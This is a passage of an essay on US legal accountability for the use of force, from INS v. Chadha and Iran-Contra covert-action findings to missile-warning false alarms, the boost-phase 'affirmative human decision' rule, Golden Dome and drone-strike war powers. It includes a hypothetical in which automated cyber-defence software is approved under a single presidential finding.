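Immigration officials decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. A provision then common in American statutes let the House of Representatives overrule that decision by its own vote, and in 1975 it did. The Supreme Court held the provision unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). To change anyone's legal rights or duties, both houses of Congress must pass a measure and present it to the president to sign or veto.

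A concurrent resolution under the War Powers Resolution passes both houses but never goes to the president, so it meets only half of the test in *INS v. Chadha*. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, notes that nobody has litigated the point but that most lawyers think *Chadha* invalidated the provision.

The argument that Congress's power to order a withdrawal survives *Chadha* is stronger than the conventional view implies. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result in *Chadha* but not with its breadth. According to The Nation (2026), he mentioned the War Powers Resolution and thought that the validity of a legislative veto might depend on its context. Just Security reports the law professor Michael Glennon's view that war is different because the Constitution gives Congress express powers over it. Demand Progress, a campaign group, adds that Congress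 wrote this provision specifically to create a binding order. One could also argue that the House in Chadha's case was taking back a power it had lawfully given away, whereas a president fighting without authorisation never received the power. However, the majority's reasoning covers any measure that alters a legal duty, and an order to withdraw troops alters one.

The courts may never decide the dispute on its merits because it is unclear who would have standing to sue, Anderson told Reuters (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Both houses first passed such a resolution in June 2026, against the war with Iran, and a White House official dismissed it as having "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

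Congress partly repaired the damage in 1983 by creating a fast route in the Senate, but not in the House, for joint resolutions, which go to the president and have the force of law if enacted. A president who wants to continue a war will veto a resolution to end it, so Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Under the 1973 design, a president needed a majority in at least one house to continue a war against the wishes of the other, but since *Chadha* the 34 senators needed to sustain a veto have been enough.

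The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019) records that the Senate first used the new route successfully in December 2018, to direct an end to American involvement in the Yemen war. Both houses passed a version in 2019, but Donald Trump vetoed it and Congress failed to override the veto.

Anderson still thinks such votes have legal effects. Government lawyers defend the president's power to use force partly by pointing to two centuries in which Congress let presidents act, and a recorded majority against a war weakens that argument. Judges normally decline war powers cases, but some have suggested that they might hear one if Congress and the president had reached a real impasse. Neither possibility has yet stopped a war, but a ban on funds ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, after more than four years.

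### From plausible denial to a signature

The War Powers Resolution covers the armed forces. During the Cold War the United States also fought and subverted governments through the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where officials had deliberately worked in a way that let nobody say who had made the decisions.

The arrangement was called plausible denial. A 1948 National Security Council directive required the CIA to plan covert operations so that, if one came to light, the government could plausibly disclaim responsibility. The directive concerned denials to foreign governments, but over time officials extended the practice to the president. Advisers hinted, used euphemisms and kept certain matters off paper so that a president could deny knowledge, perhaps truthfully. In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro but could not establish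 whether any president had approved them.

Accountability requires an identifiable decision-maker and reasons that can be reconstructed, and plausible denial deliberately removes both. Opaque software could remove them without anyone intending it. A president who wanted deniability in 1960 had to rely on the discretion of a dozen subordinates, any of whom might later testify.

Congress moved against the practice at the end of 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, co-sponsored by Harold Hughes, the senator who had exposed the Cambodian raids. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found that each one was important to national security and reported it to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". This determination is called a "finding". According to the Wikipedia article *Presidential finding*, its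 purpose was to make responsibility clearly attributable to the president. After 1974, a president could not deny knowing about such an operation without either lying or admitting that the CIA had broken the law.

The amendment covered only the CIA and did not require the president to write anything down. It also required reports to as many as eight committees, which the agency thought would lead to leaks.

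The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 reduced the number of committees receiving reports on covert action to two, the intelligence committees of the House and the Senate, but it required more reporting. All agencies involved in intelligence had to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" and tell them in advance about significant operations. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight people: the party leaders in each house, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If the president gave no advance notice at all, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Within six years, President Ronald Reagan's administration had shown that this phrase did not effectively limit delay.

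### Iran-Contra

In 1985 members of Reagan's staff were trying to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Iran had influence over the kidnappers and needed weapons for its war with Iraq. The United States had an arms embargo on Iran and was urging other countries to do the same.

In August 1985 Israel began sending American-made anti-tank missiles to Iran, on the understanding that the United States would replace them. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said Reagan had approved this in conversation. Reagan's chief of staff remembered it differently, and there was no document. When a review board questioned Reagan in early 1987, he first said he had approved the shipment beforehand, then said he had not, and finally wrote to the board that he did not remember. Administration lawyers had meanwhile argued that an oral approval was a valid finding. They had a legal case, since the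 statute did not require a finding to be in writing. But an oral approval was useless for establishing who had decided, because the only evidence of it was the memory of officials who had reason to misremember.

In November 1985 the CIA helped fly anti-aircraft missiles to Iran. When the agency's deputy director, John McMahon, learned of it, he insisted on a presidential finding. The agency's lawyers drafted one that also ratified what officials had already done, and Reagan signed it on 5 December. A year later, with investigators on the way, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, tore up the signed copy. He testified that it would have embarrassed the president politically, since it described a straight exchange of arms for hostages.

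Retroactive approval can be legitimate when a president seeks it from someone else who can refuse. Fisher's *Presidential Power in National Security* describes how Abraham Lincoln blockaded the South and raised troops without authority at the start of the Civil War. Lincoln then told Congress what he had done, conceded that it might not be "strictly legal", and asked for approval, which Congress granted by statute. Congress could have refused or impeached him. In December 1985, President Reagan retroactively approved his officials' conduct himself, in a document that Congress never saw.

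On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed another finding, this time before the operation it covered. Poindexter briefed him aloud from a memo and noted on it that he had done so. In the finding, Reagan authorised direct American arms sales and ordered the CIA director, William Casey, not to inform Congress until Reagan told him to. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Casey signed an agreement with the Senate committee several months later that promised advance notice whenever significant military equipment was to go to an ongoing operation for the first time. The missile sales were still secret then, and Congress learned of them in November, when a Beirut magazine reported them.

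Congress had therefore gone ten months without notice. That December the Justice Department advised that the words "in a timely fashion" left the timing almost entirely to the president. Money from the sales had also gone to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels to whom Congress had cut off military aid. It passed through a network of private agents and foreign donors that no presidential finding mentioned. Oliver North, a staff member of the National Security Council, ran much of the network.

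Juries convicted North and Poindexter for their roles in the affair, but appeals courts threw out the verdicts because the men had testified to Congress under immunity. Investigators still reconstructed most of the story from surviving messages, ledgers and the January finding, even though the people involved had tried to avoid leaving written records.

### The law of 1991

A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee took up in the late 1980s contained much of the wording that became law. President George H. W. Bush vetoed one version in 1990 because it would have treated some requests to foreign governments as covert actions in themselves. He signed a revised version in August 1991. Congress has since amended the law several times, and the current text is in the U.S. Code under *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

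The president may not authorise a covert action without determining that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The determination must be in a finding, and most of the rules for findings can be traced to a particular abuse in the Reagan years:

- The finding must be in writing. If there is no time, somebody must record the president's decision when it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours.
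- A finding cannot approve anything that has already happened, apart from a decision within that 48-hour exception.
- It must list every government agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it.
- It must disclose whether outsiders, such as foreign governments or private donors, will do so.
- It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute.

A neighbouring section of the Code bars every agency from spending money on a covert action until there is a finding.

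The president must report the finding to both intelligence committees as soon as possible and before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, the president may report only to the eight leaders. Congress also kept the old exception that lets a president give no advance notice, but the president must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons. The law still does not set a number of days. Congress had to accept that open deadline to get a president to sign the law, and it is the law's weakest part.

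Leaders briefed through this narrow channel usually cannot consult their staff or colleagues, and may have no practical way to object. Fisher gives an example from outside covert action. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only the eight about a surveillance programme, and did not ask Congress to approve it until the *New York Times* had disclosed it. Nixon's defenders had similarly counted informing a few members about Cambodia as notice to Congress. Congress tightened the rules in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for limiting access, review the restriction every 180 days, and provide all committee members with a general description of what the eight have seen. The president must also record which members learned of a finding and when, so that a legislator cannot plausibly deny knowing of it either.

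The committees cannot veto a finding. They can question it, argue with the president in private, or persuade Congress to refuse the money.

The two reporting systems differ most in who is told and when. In an open war, the president tells all of Congress, usually after the first strike. In a covert action, the president tells a few dozen people at most, but is supposed to tell them beforehand. The public gets some explanation of an open war, even if it is thin, and normally gets none of a covert action.

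### What a signature secures

A finding records, before a covert action begins, which president approved it and for what purpose. Few other decisions to use force come with a similar record. Ingber (2024), in *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo*, argues that the power to use force has spread, formally and informally, to lower-level officials across the executive branch, and that the president sometimes does not control how they use it. A CIA officer, by contrast, cannot carry out a covert action until the president signs a finding for it, unless an earlier finding already covers it.

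Eisenhower, too, approved his predelegation of nuclear authority in writing and in advance. If the 1991 rules had applied to nuclear weapons, he would also have had to send Congress a copy, and the Pentagon could not have told Zablocki's researcher in 1975 that only the president could authorise their use.

A finding does less to record the president's reasons. The law requires a purpose and a judgement of necessity, but not the intelligence behind either. The committees may demand the supporting documents, including the legal basis. A signature does not prove that the president understood what he was signing, as Reagan's oral briefing in January 1986 suggests, but it does establish that he cannot hand the responsibility to somebody else.

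### One finding for thousands of choices

Suppose that the CIA, rather than the Air Force, runs the air base's cyber defence and intends its counter-attacks to look like accidents. The agency matters because the law exempts "traditional" military activities, and the government would probably apply that exemption to an Air Force system. The system may respond two thousand times a month. Could the president cover all these responses with one finding?

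The text of the covert action law probably allows a president to approve, in a single finding, a programme in which an automated system makes the daily choices. The law defines a covert action as an "activity or activities", and presidents have long signed findings for whole programmes and left those choices to officers. Congress planned for such findings by requiring the president to notify the intelligence committees in writing of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding, just as for a new one. Since 2010 the law has listed what the president must consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant, including a serious risk of loss of life, an expansion of authority and likely damage to diplomatic relations.

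That list was written for undertakings that people plan. If the president treats the entire automated programme as one undertaking, the committees hear about it only once, however many power stations it attacks. If every response counts separately, the CIA must send two thousand notices a month, most of them about blocked servers. It is more sensible to report only the responses that could kill somebody. If those are one in five hundred, the CIA would send four notices a month, few enough for a committee to read.

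But at this speed, the software would have to pick out those four in advance. In the scenario, it set off the implant without foreseeing that a dozen workers would die in the fire. A system that misjudges the danger of an attack will also fail to flag it for Congress, so the dangerous attacks most worth reporting are the most likely to be missed. The obvious remedy is to stop relying on the software to sort attacks and to require a person's approval for any attack on certain categories of target, such as power stations and hospitals, though the software would then lose some of the speed that justified using it.

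A president who signs a finding for a single raid judges that raid, whereas approving a system means accepting an error rate. For example, a system might be allowed to strike back whenever it estimates at least a 94 per cent chance that it has identified the right attacker. If those estimates are accurate, up to sixty of every thousand responses will hit the wrong party. Those sixty serve no "identifiable foreign policy objective", yet the president has approved them as surely as the rest. If the estimates are overconfident, the number is higher and the president doesn't know it.

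An honest finding for such a system would therefore need some things that no finding has had to contain. Taking the law's requirements in turn:

| The law requires | For the automated system, the finding would have to give |
|---|---|
| An identifiable objective | The adversaries and kinds of attack it covers, not "the defence of American networks" |
| Approval before the act | The version of the software, the responses it may choose, the most damage it may do, and the error rate in tests |
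| The agencies taking part | The agency that runs it, and the officer with the power to switch it off |
| Any outside participants | Allied services whose data can trigger a response |
| Notice of significant changes | The events that count as a change: a new model, a lower threshold, another country on the list |

The entry for outside participants does not cover government contractors, so the finding need not disclose the company that trained the model, although the company's choices may influence what happens more than any officer's. The president could disclose the company voluntarily. Congress could also require findings to expire, which the law does not do, because a model trained on last year's intrusions may perform badly on this year's.

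Intelligence officials would object that an adversary who obtained a document like this could stay just below the threshold, or imitate a third country well enough to pass it. This is a serious objection, and the eight-leader channel exists for such secrets. But that channel would give the error rate to eight politicians who lack the technical staff to question it. Full committees with cleared specialists would do better, at a somewhat greater risk of a leak, which seems worth taking for a system that can start a war.

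Human officers working under a broad finding also make choices that the president never sees, but a committee can question them about those choices. It could not question the software, even if the finding were detailed.

The ban on retroactive approval would be unusually severe when applied to the software. After the fire, the president's lawyers might discover that the implant was in a country the finding did not list, or that the damage exceeded the finding's limit. The 48-hour exception would not help them, because it only delays the written finding for a decision the president has already made. The president made no decision that night, so no later signature could make the attack lawful. The CIA would have to report it to the committees as a "significant failure", the law's term for such events.

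## Computers in missile warning and missile defence, 1979 to 1988

By the late 1970s, the first sign of a nuclear attack on the United States would have been numbers on a computer screen. Satellites watched for the heat of missile engines, and radars tracked the missiles in flight. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, processed the data and sent the results to three command posts (the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska). The system gave false warnings of a Soviet attack once in November 1979 and twice in June 1980.

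The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked members Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate the June alarms. In 1964 Goldwater had wanted to give local commanders authority over small nuclear weapons.

### A faulty chip

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed the first June alarm. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews on alert to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

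Within minutes all four command posts had concluded the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a "threat assessment conference", the second of three levels of emergency call, mainly to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. But that call triggered other procedures, and in the Pacific an airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

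NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the message began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. Nobody at NORAD noticed, because NORAD had no display of the messages it sent. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

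The alarm of 9 November 1979 occurred because someone had accidentally put simulated data into NORAD's computers, which then showed a mass raid.

The chip cost 46 cents, but GAO (1985), the audit office of Congress, put the eventual cost of the repairs at more than $16 million. It also blamed lax test procedures. Its witness told a congressional committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater, however, wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly, and starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of sending it to attack.

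The senators worried instead about whether the officers who dismissed the warning would have recognised a real attack that arrived behind a stream of bad data. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the dismissal. Their concern was fair, because anyone who had seen through two false attacks in four days had some reason to doubt a third.

### What the Senate learned

Ambiguous warnings were routine. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to judge whether something the sensors had picked up threatened North America, and 3,703 more about other events. Four cases went to a second-level conference. A falling rocket body caused one, a Soviet training launch another, and the computer errors of November 1979 and June 1980 the other two. Nobody had ever convened the third level, which brings in the president. NORAD officials thought faulty equipment produced a false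 message two or three times a year, but nobody had kept count before June 1980.

Congress got these answers quickly. The chairman asked for an investigation on 20 June 1980, and an unclassified report was ready by 9 October. Five years earlier, the Pentagon had given Clement Zablocki's researcher a misleading answer about advance authority for commanders. One likely reason for the difference is that the events of June 1980 involved no presidential decision, so a full account embarrassed only the Air Force and its suppliers.

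Congress struggled to get the warning system fixed. Four Air Force commands shared its management, so no single general was accountable for it. Federal law required the Pentagon to buy warning computers through the same procedures as payroll computers, and a system conceived in 1968 did not enter service until 1979. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, published in 1981, described delays, rising costs and weak performance in the computer upgrade, which three earlier GAO reports had covered. In 1985 GAO found that the system still used incompatible computers.

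The duty officers got it right partly because they could compare two sources. NORAD's processed message showed an attack, but the direct sensor feeds showed none. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officer to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Software that merges every source into one estimate, like the 94 per cent in the air-base scenario, would make the comparison impossible unless its designers kept the raw feeds on view.

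### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. Its attraction is that the enemy cannot destroy those missiles on the ground. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) traces the development of the American capability from 1959 to 1979.

According to Hart and Goldwater, a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about thirty minutes to arrive, and a submarine missile could have taken much less. Submarine missiles could also have destroyed many of the sensors and command posts first, so the warning system might have worked fully for only part of that time. Satellites would have detected the launch almost at once, but the radars that confirm a land-based attack would have picked it up only several minutes later. Officers would then have had to confer, reach the president, explain the options and send out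 the order, which would have left the president a few minutes at best to decide.

Eisenhower's predelegation was meant for cases in which nobody could reach the president. Under launch on warning, the president still decides, but must rely on computer evidence without time to question it. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the launch-on-warning capability an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" in a speech quoted by the National Security Archive (2001). In 2021 Rudesill still counted more than 500 long-range American missiles on continuous alert.

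### A computer's declaration of war

Clifford Johnson, a Californian, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asking the federal courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and Johnson appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The transcript of the appeal hearing in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985) shows that three judges took the idea of an automated war seriously.

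Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued first that a launch in peacetime, perhaps in response to a false alarm, would start a nuclear war that Congress had not declared. Second, she argued that such a launch would mean the president had delegated to a computer a judgement that the Constitution gives to the commander in chief. When a judge asked whether Congress could solve the problem by approving the system, Brisson said that approval would answer only the first argument, so on her theory even the president and Congress together could not delegate this decision to a computer.

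One judge made the argument more sharply than she had. As he understood it, "the decision whether to strike would be turned over to a computer", so installing the system would amount to deciding in advance to fight, and the president would effectively declare war on the day it went live. The same reasoning would apply to the order the president signed a year before the air-base attack.

John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He relied on the political question doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). It leaves a matter to the elected branches if, for example, the Constitution assigns it to them or no workable legal standard exists. Penrose argued that military and diplomatic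 affairs belong to the president and Congress, and that Congress had approved the capability by funding it. A judge objected that appropriating money does not amount to approval.

Penrose conceded that courts might step in if a president waged a prolonged war that Congress refused to declare. But a nuclear exchange would be over long before such a case could reach a judge. He added that a missile from a submarine off Washington might land in three minutes, and that Johnson's reading of the Constitution would stop both elected branches from preparing any response to it.

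In 1988 the court, in an opinion by Judge Beezer, treated Johnson's challenge as a political question and declined to decide it, so it did not rule on whether a president may lawfully let a machine order a response to an attack. Johnson's factual case had been weak. Because the government had not answered the complaint, the judges at the 1985 hearing had to assume that its allegations were true. But Johnson had attached the findings of Senators Hart and Goldwater, who had concluded that trained people judged the data at every step and that only they could order a response. An outsider could not establish whether secret procedures had changed since then, and Brisson told the judges that her client did not want to question military witnesses about their orders.

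### "Affirmative human decision"

Brisson had told the judges that her client did not object to machines that intercepted incoming missiles. Congress was more cautious about such machines. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan had called for a defence against ballistic missiles, and his proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) set out the aims and phases of the research.

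A ballistic missile is easiest to stop in its boost phase, while its engines are burning and its warhead is still attached. That phase lasts about three minutes, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb 2026), a physicist's seminar on the programme's modern successor. In that time a person or a machine has to detect the launch, decide that it is a threat and fire. Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether engineers could produce dependable software for a system that could do this, and separately legislated on who should decide.

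Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) bars every federal agency from planning, funding or supporting command systems that would let defences against ballistic missiles in the boost phase, or the phase just after it, open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

The most important word in the law is "affirmative", which requires a person to give approval. An officer who only watches the software and can stop it does not meet that requirement. The restriction also applies long before a system is installed, because an agency breaks the law by funding a forbidden design.

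Other parts of the sentence are vague. Congress did not define the "appropriate level of authority", which could mean the president or a duty officer. It did not require the Pentagon to report whom it had chosen. It also did not settle whether an officer could decide in advance, such as by approving all interceptions for the next twelve hours of a crisis. The phrase "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" suggests a decision about an actual launch, but a government lawyer could argue that it allows advance approval, which would look much like Eisenhower's instructions.

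Section 224 covers only the minutes after launch, so it does not apply to the main American defence against long-range missiles, which works in midcourse, when the warhead is coasting through space. The difference makes some sense, because midcourse lasts twenty to thirty minutes and leaves more time for a person to think. A mistake in the boost phase may also be graver, because destroying a rocket over Russia would be an attack on Russia, even if the rocket was carrying a weather satellite.

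The government's compilation of the act, dated 6 February 2025, still lists section 224 as current law. Congress repealed the neighbouring section 222 in January 2011 but left section 224 in place. It has since passed a defence act for the 2026 fiscal year that, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*, revises national missile defence policy to match President Trump's plans. Anyone relying on section 224 now would need to check that act first.

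### The price of a human decision in Golden Dome

In one of the first executive orders of his second term, Trump revived the idea of shooting missiles down from orbit, through a programme called Golden Dome. Congress had already directed the Missile Defense Agency in 2017 to develop a space-based layer capable of boost-phase defence. That provision, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, does not address who decides to fire.

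In November 2025 the Space Force gave awards to 18 contractors it did not name for prototype boost-phase interceptors, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). Section 224 should already apply to the command system for those interceptors. In December the Space Force asked for proposals for space-based midcourse interceptors, which Section 224 does not cover. An official quoted in the article said that artificial intelligence would power the command network and coordinate the sensors and interceptors.

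Under section 224, software can track a missile and propose a shot as long as a person approves it. Some people in the industry want to give software a larger role. Defense One reported that at a 2025 symposium, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where people would supervise more and act less. If that meant the software could fire unless somebody stopped it, section 224 would forbid it in the boost phase.

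*The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, pointed out that allowing more time for a human decision requires many more interceptors. Interceptors circle the Earth, and only those near the launch site can reach the missile before its engines stop. Suppose the engines burn for three minutes and detection takes thirty seconds. An interceptor flying at six kilometres a second for the remaining 150 seconds can reach a missile 900 kilometres away, ignoring the time it needs to speed up. If an officer takes thirty seconds to decide, its reach falls to 720 kilometres. The area it can protect shrinks with the square of the distance, so the country would need about 56 per cent more interceptors for the same coverage.

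General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that boost-phase interceptors might never be affordable, and that without affordability "we will not go into production" (Defense One, 2026). *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that twelve contenders had passed the first of four milestones by August. If the programme survives, cutting the officer's thirty seconds will be an obvious way to save money.

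Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, because with less time the operator becomes a rubber stamp. But the proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which presumably include boost-phase interceptors. Although Section 224 sets no minimum time, it would remain the stricter rule for those interceptors because it allows no exceptions.

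### Iran Air Flight 655

Requiring a human decision does not ensure that the decision is right. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot the airliner down with missiles over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised system that tracks aircraft and guides the ship's missiles.

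Relatives of four of the passengers sued the United States and twelve defence contractors that had supplied the ship or its equipment, including Aegis, according to Judge Tashima's opinion in *Nejad v. United States*. Because they sued all of them, the families did not have to know beforehand whether the crew or the equipment had failed. Court opinions in such cases can be an outsider's only detailed account of how the people and the computers interacted, if the court gets as far as hearing the evidence.

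The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal over the shooting, *Koohi v. U.S.*, in 1992, four years after it had ruled against Johnson. The judges noted that courts had allowed damages claims over negligently operated naval vessels, including one over a collision with a merchant ship. They nevertheless ruled against the families because federal law bars claims that arise from combat in time of war, and they applied that bar even though Congress had not declared war.

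## Drones and cyber operations, 2001 to 2020

The War Powers Resolution applies when a president sends American forces into hostilities. Congress wrote it with Vietnam in mind, where hundreds of thousands of soldiers fought and voters could see how many died. Since 2001 presidents have increasingly used force in ways that put few Americans in danger, first with armed drones and then through computer networks. Neither fits easily into laws that Congress wrote for troop deployments.

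Drones raised few legal problems at first because Congress had already approved the war in which presidents mostly used them. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The law named no country and had no end date, so presidents could send drones somewhere new without asking Congress again. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, puts the number of strikes under President Barack Obama at around 500, in countries including Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In Libya in 2011, however, the enemy was Muammar Qadhafi's government, which the 2001 law did not cover.

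### Libya and the word "hostilities"

American forces began striking Libya on 19 March 2011 to enforce a United Nations resolution on protecting civilians from Qadhafi's army. Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours. On 4 April NATO took command and the Americans moved mainly to refuelling and intelligence, though they still attacked air defences and, from 23 April, fired missiles from Predator drones. The sixty days allowed by the War Powers Resolution ended on 20 May. Obama continued the operation without authorisation from Congress, and on 15 June the White House told Congress that he did not need it because the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

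Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. In *Libya and War Powers* (2011), he argued that Congress had deliberately left the word "hostilities" vague and that its meaning had to come from practice. He relied on a 1975 letter from government lawyers to Clement Zablocki, which described hostilities as active exchanges of fire with enemy units. Koh did not dispute the time limit, and he confirmed in his written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), that the executive branch still considered it constitutional.

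His case rested on four features of the operation. The main critics were Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, and the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher. Fisher's testimony that day, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), rejected the argument entirely.

| Koh's claim | His evidence | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| The mission was limited | NATO led it, under a UN mandate to protect civilians | Lugar thought it had grown into a campaign to remove Qadhafi |
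| American forces faced little danger | No American had died, and there were no exchanges of fire | The Pentagon was paying crews an extra $225 a month for "imminent danger" |
| The conflict was unlikely to escalate | There were no ground troops, and earlier presidents had denied "hostilities" in riskier operations | The precedents are presidents' own readings of a law meant to restrain them |
| The military means were modest | American forces dropped a tiny fraction of the bombs they had dropped on Kosovo in 1999 | Lugar asked whether people giving the Taliban similar support would be taking part in hostilities |

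Koh answered the point about danger pay well, since the Pentagon also gives it to troops in Greece and Indonesia. His precedents were less convincing. In Grenada in 1983, 1,900 Americans landed and nearly twenty died, yet the Reagan administration never acknowledged hostilities. Koh inferred that a bombing campaign without American casualties could not count as hostilities either, but one could equally infer that Reagan had broken the law. It helped Koh that the leaders of both parties in Congress had recently said that Obama was complying with the law or that it did not apply.

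The bombing of Cambodia is the hardest case for his reading. Fisher pointed out that the bombing had helped persuade Congress to pass the law, although it too involved no sustained exchanges of fire and few American losses. The Congress of 1973 is therefore unlikely to have intended a definition of "hostilities" that excluded it.

The drafting history of the War Powers Resolution also counts against Koh. According to a 1973 House report, the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered it somewhat broader. Yet Koh told Lugar that the United States was in an armed conflict in Libya under international law but not in hostilities under the Resolution, which made the supposedly broader term cover less. Koh replied that the two legal tests were distinct and that the report had defined neither term. Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought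 Koh was struggling on this point.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions within the government, had accepted that Obama could start the Libya operation without Congress. But it did not agree that there were no hostilities, so Obama relied on Koh and the White House counsel instead. That weakens the usual internal check, since a president who can choose among lawyers is likely to find one who agrees. Senators on the committee complained that the White House had made Congress "irrelevant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators turn up heat over legality of Libya action* (2011).

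### When no American can be shot

Koh stressed that his conclusion depended on an unusual combination of all four conditions. But a government that fights with machines always meets one of them, because its own people face no danger. It can also argue more easily that the fighting will not escalate, since there are no soldiers to rescue or avenge. Fisher warned that a powerful country could "pulverize" another, perhaps with nuclear weapons, without entering hostilities. Koh's fourth condition would rule out that extreme, but not small strikes that continue for years.

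In 2025 Donald Trump's second administration went further than Koh. That autumn, American forces began killing people on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs from Latin America. Ravert records that on 3 November, by which time the strikes had killed more than sixty people, the administration declared that they were not hostilities. Officials explained that drones launched from ships had carried out most of the strikes, and that the ships were too far away for the boats' crews to harm any American. Koh could at least cite a NATO command and a UN mandate, but the administration relied mainly on the distance between the ships and the boats.

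One argument for treating remote force more leniently is that legislators should find it easier to stop. They hesitate to vote against a war while soldiers are in the field, and Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, notes that they have more room to condemn an operation that is short or involves few troops. But fewer voters notice a campaign of drone strikes, so members of Congress have less reason to try to stop it.

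In the air-base scenario, the exposure test could delay the legal start of hostilities. No American is in danger when the defensive software starts a fire in the neighbour's power station. Americans come under fire only when the neighbour's missiles arrive, and on Koh's reasoning, government lawyers could say that hostilities began with that response. They would have to argue that escalation had seemed unlikely beforehand, as the people who installed the system presumably believed.

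### Who could approve a drone strike

Congress was largely uninvolved, so the effective limits on drone strikes were rules that presidents wrote for their own officials. Pressure for such rules grew after September 2011, when a drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda cleric in Yemen. In a paper that November, the Justice Department said the government could kill a citizen abroad who posed an "imminent threat" and whom it could not feasibly capture, if the strike obeyed the law of war. The department defined "imminent" loosely. Members of the House Judiciary Committee asked for the underlying legal memos, and the administration at first refused.

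Obama signed his guidance on targeted strikes in May 2013. It applied outside "areas of active hostilities" such as Afghanistan, so it covered places like Yemen and Somalia. The government released most of the text in 2016 after a lawsuit. The military or the CIA had to submit a plan for operations to the president. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments then reviewed each proposed target. If the heads of those departments all agreed, the head of the agency that had nominated the target could approve the strike after informing the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. Ordinarily, the target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and officials needed near certainty that no civilian would be hurt.

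Later presidents moved the decision down and up again:

- In 2017 Trump replaced the guidance with plans for each country. Commanders could choose targets within a plan without sending each name through Washington, and could strike ordinary members of a group who posed no imminent threat to Americans.
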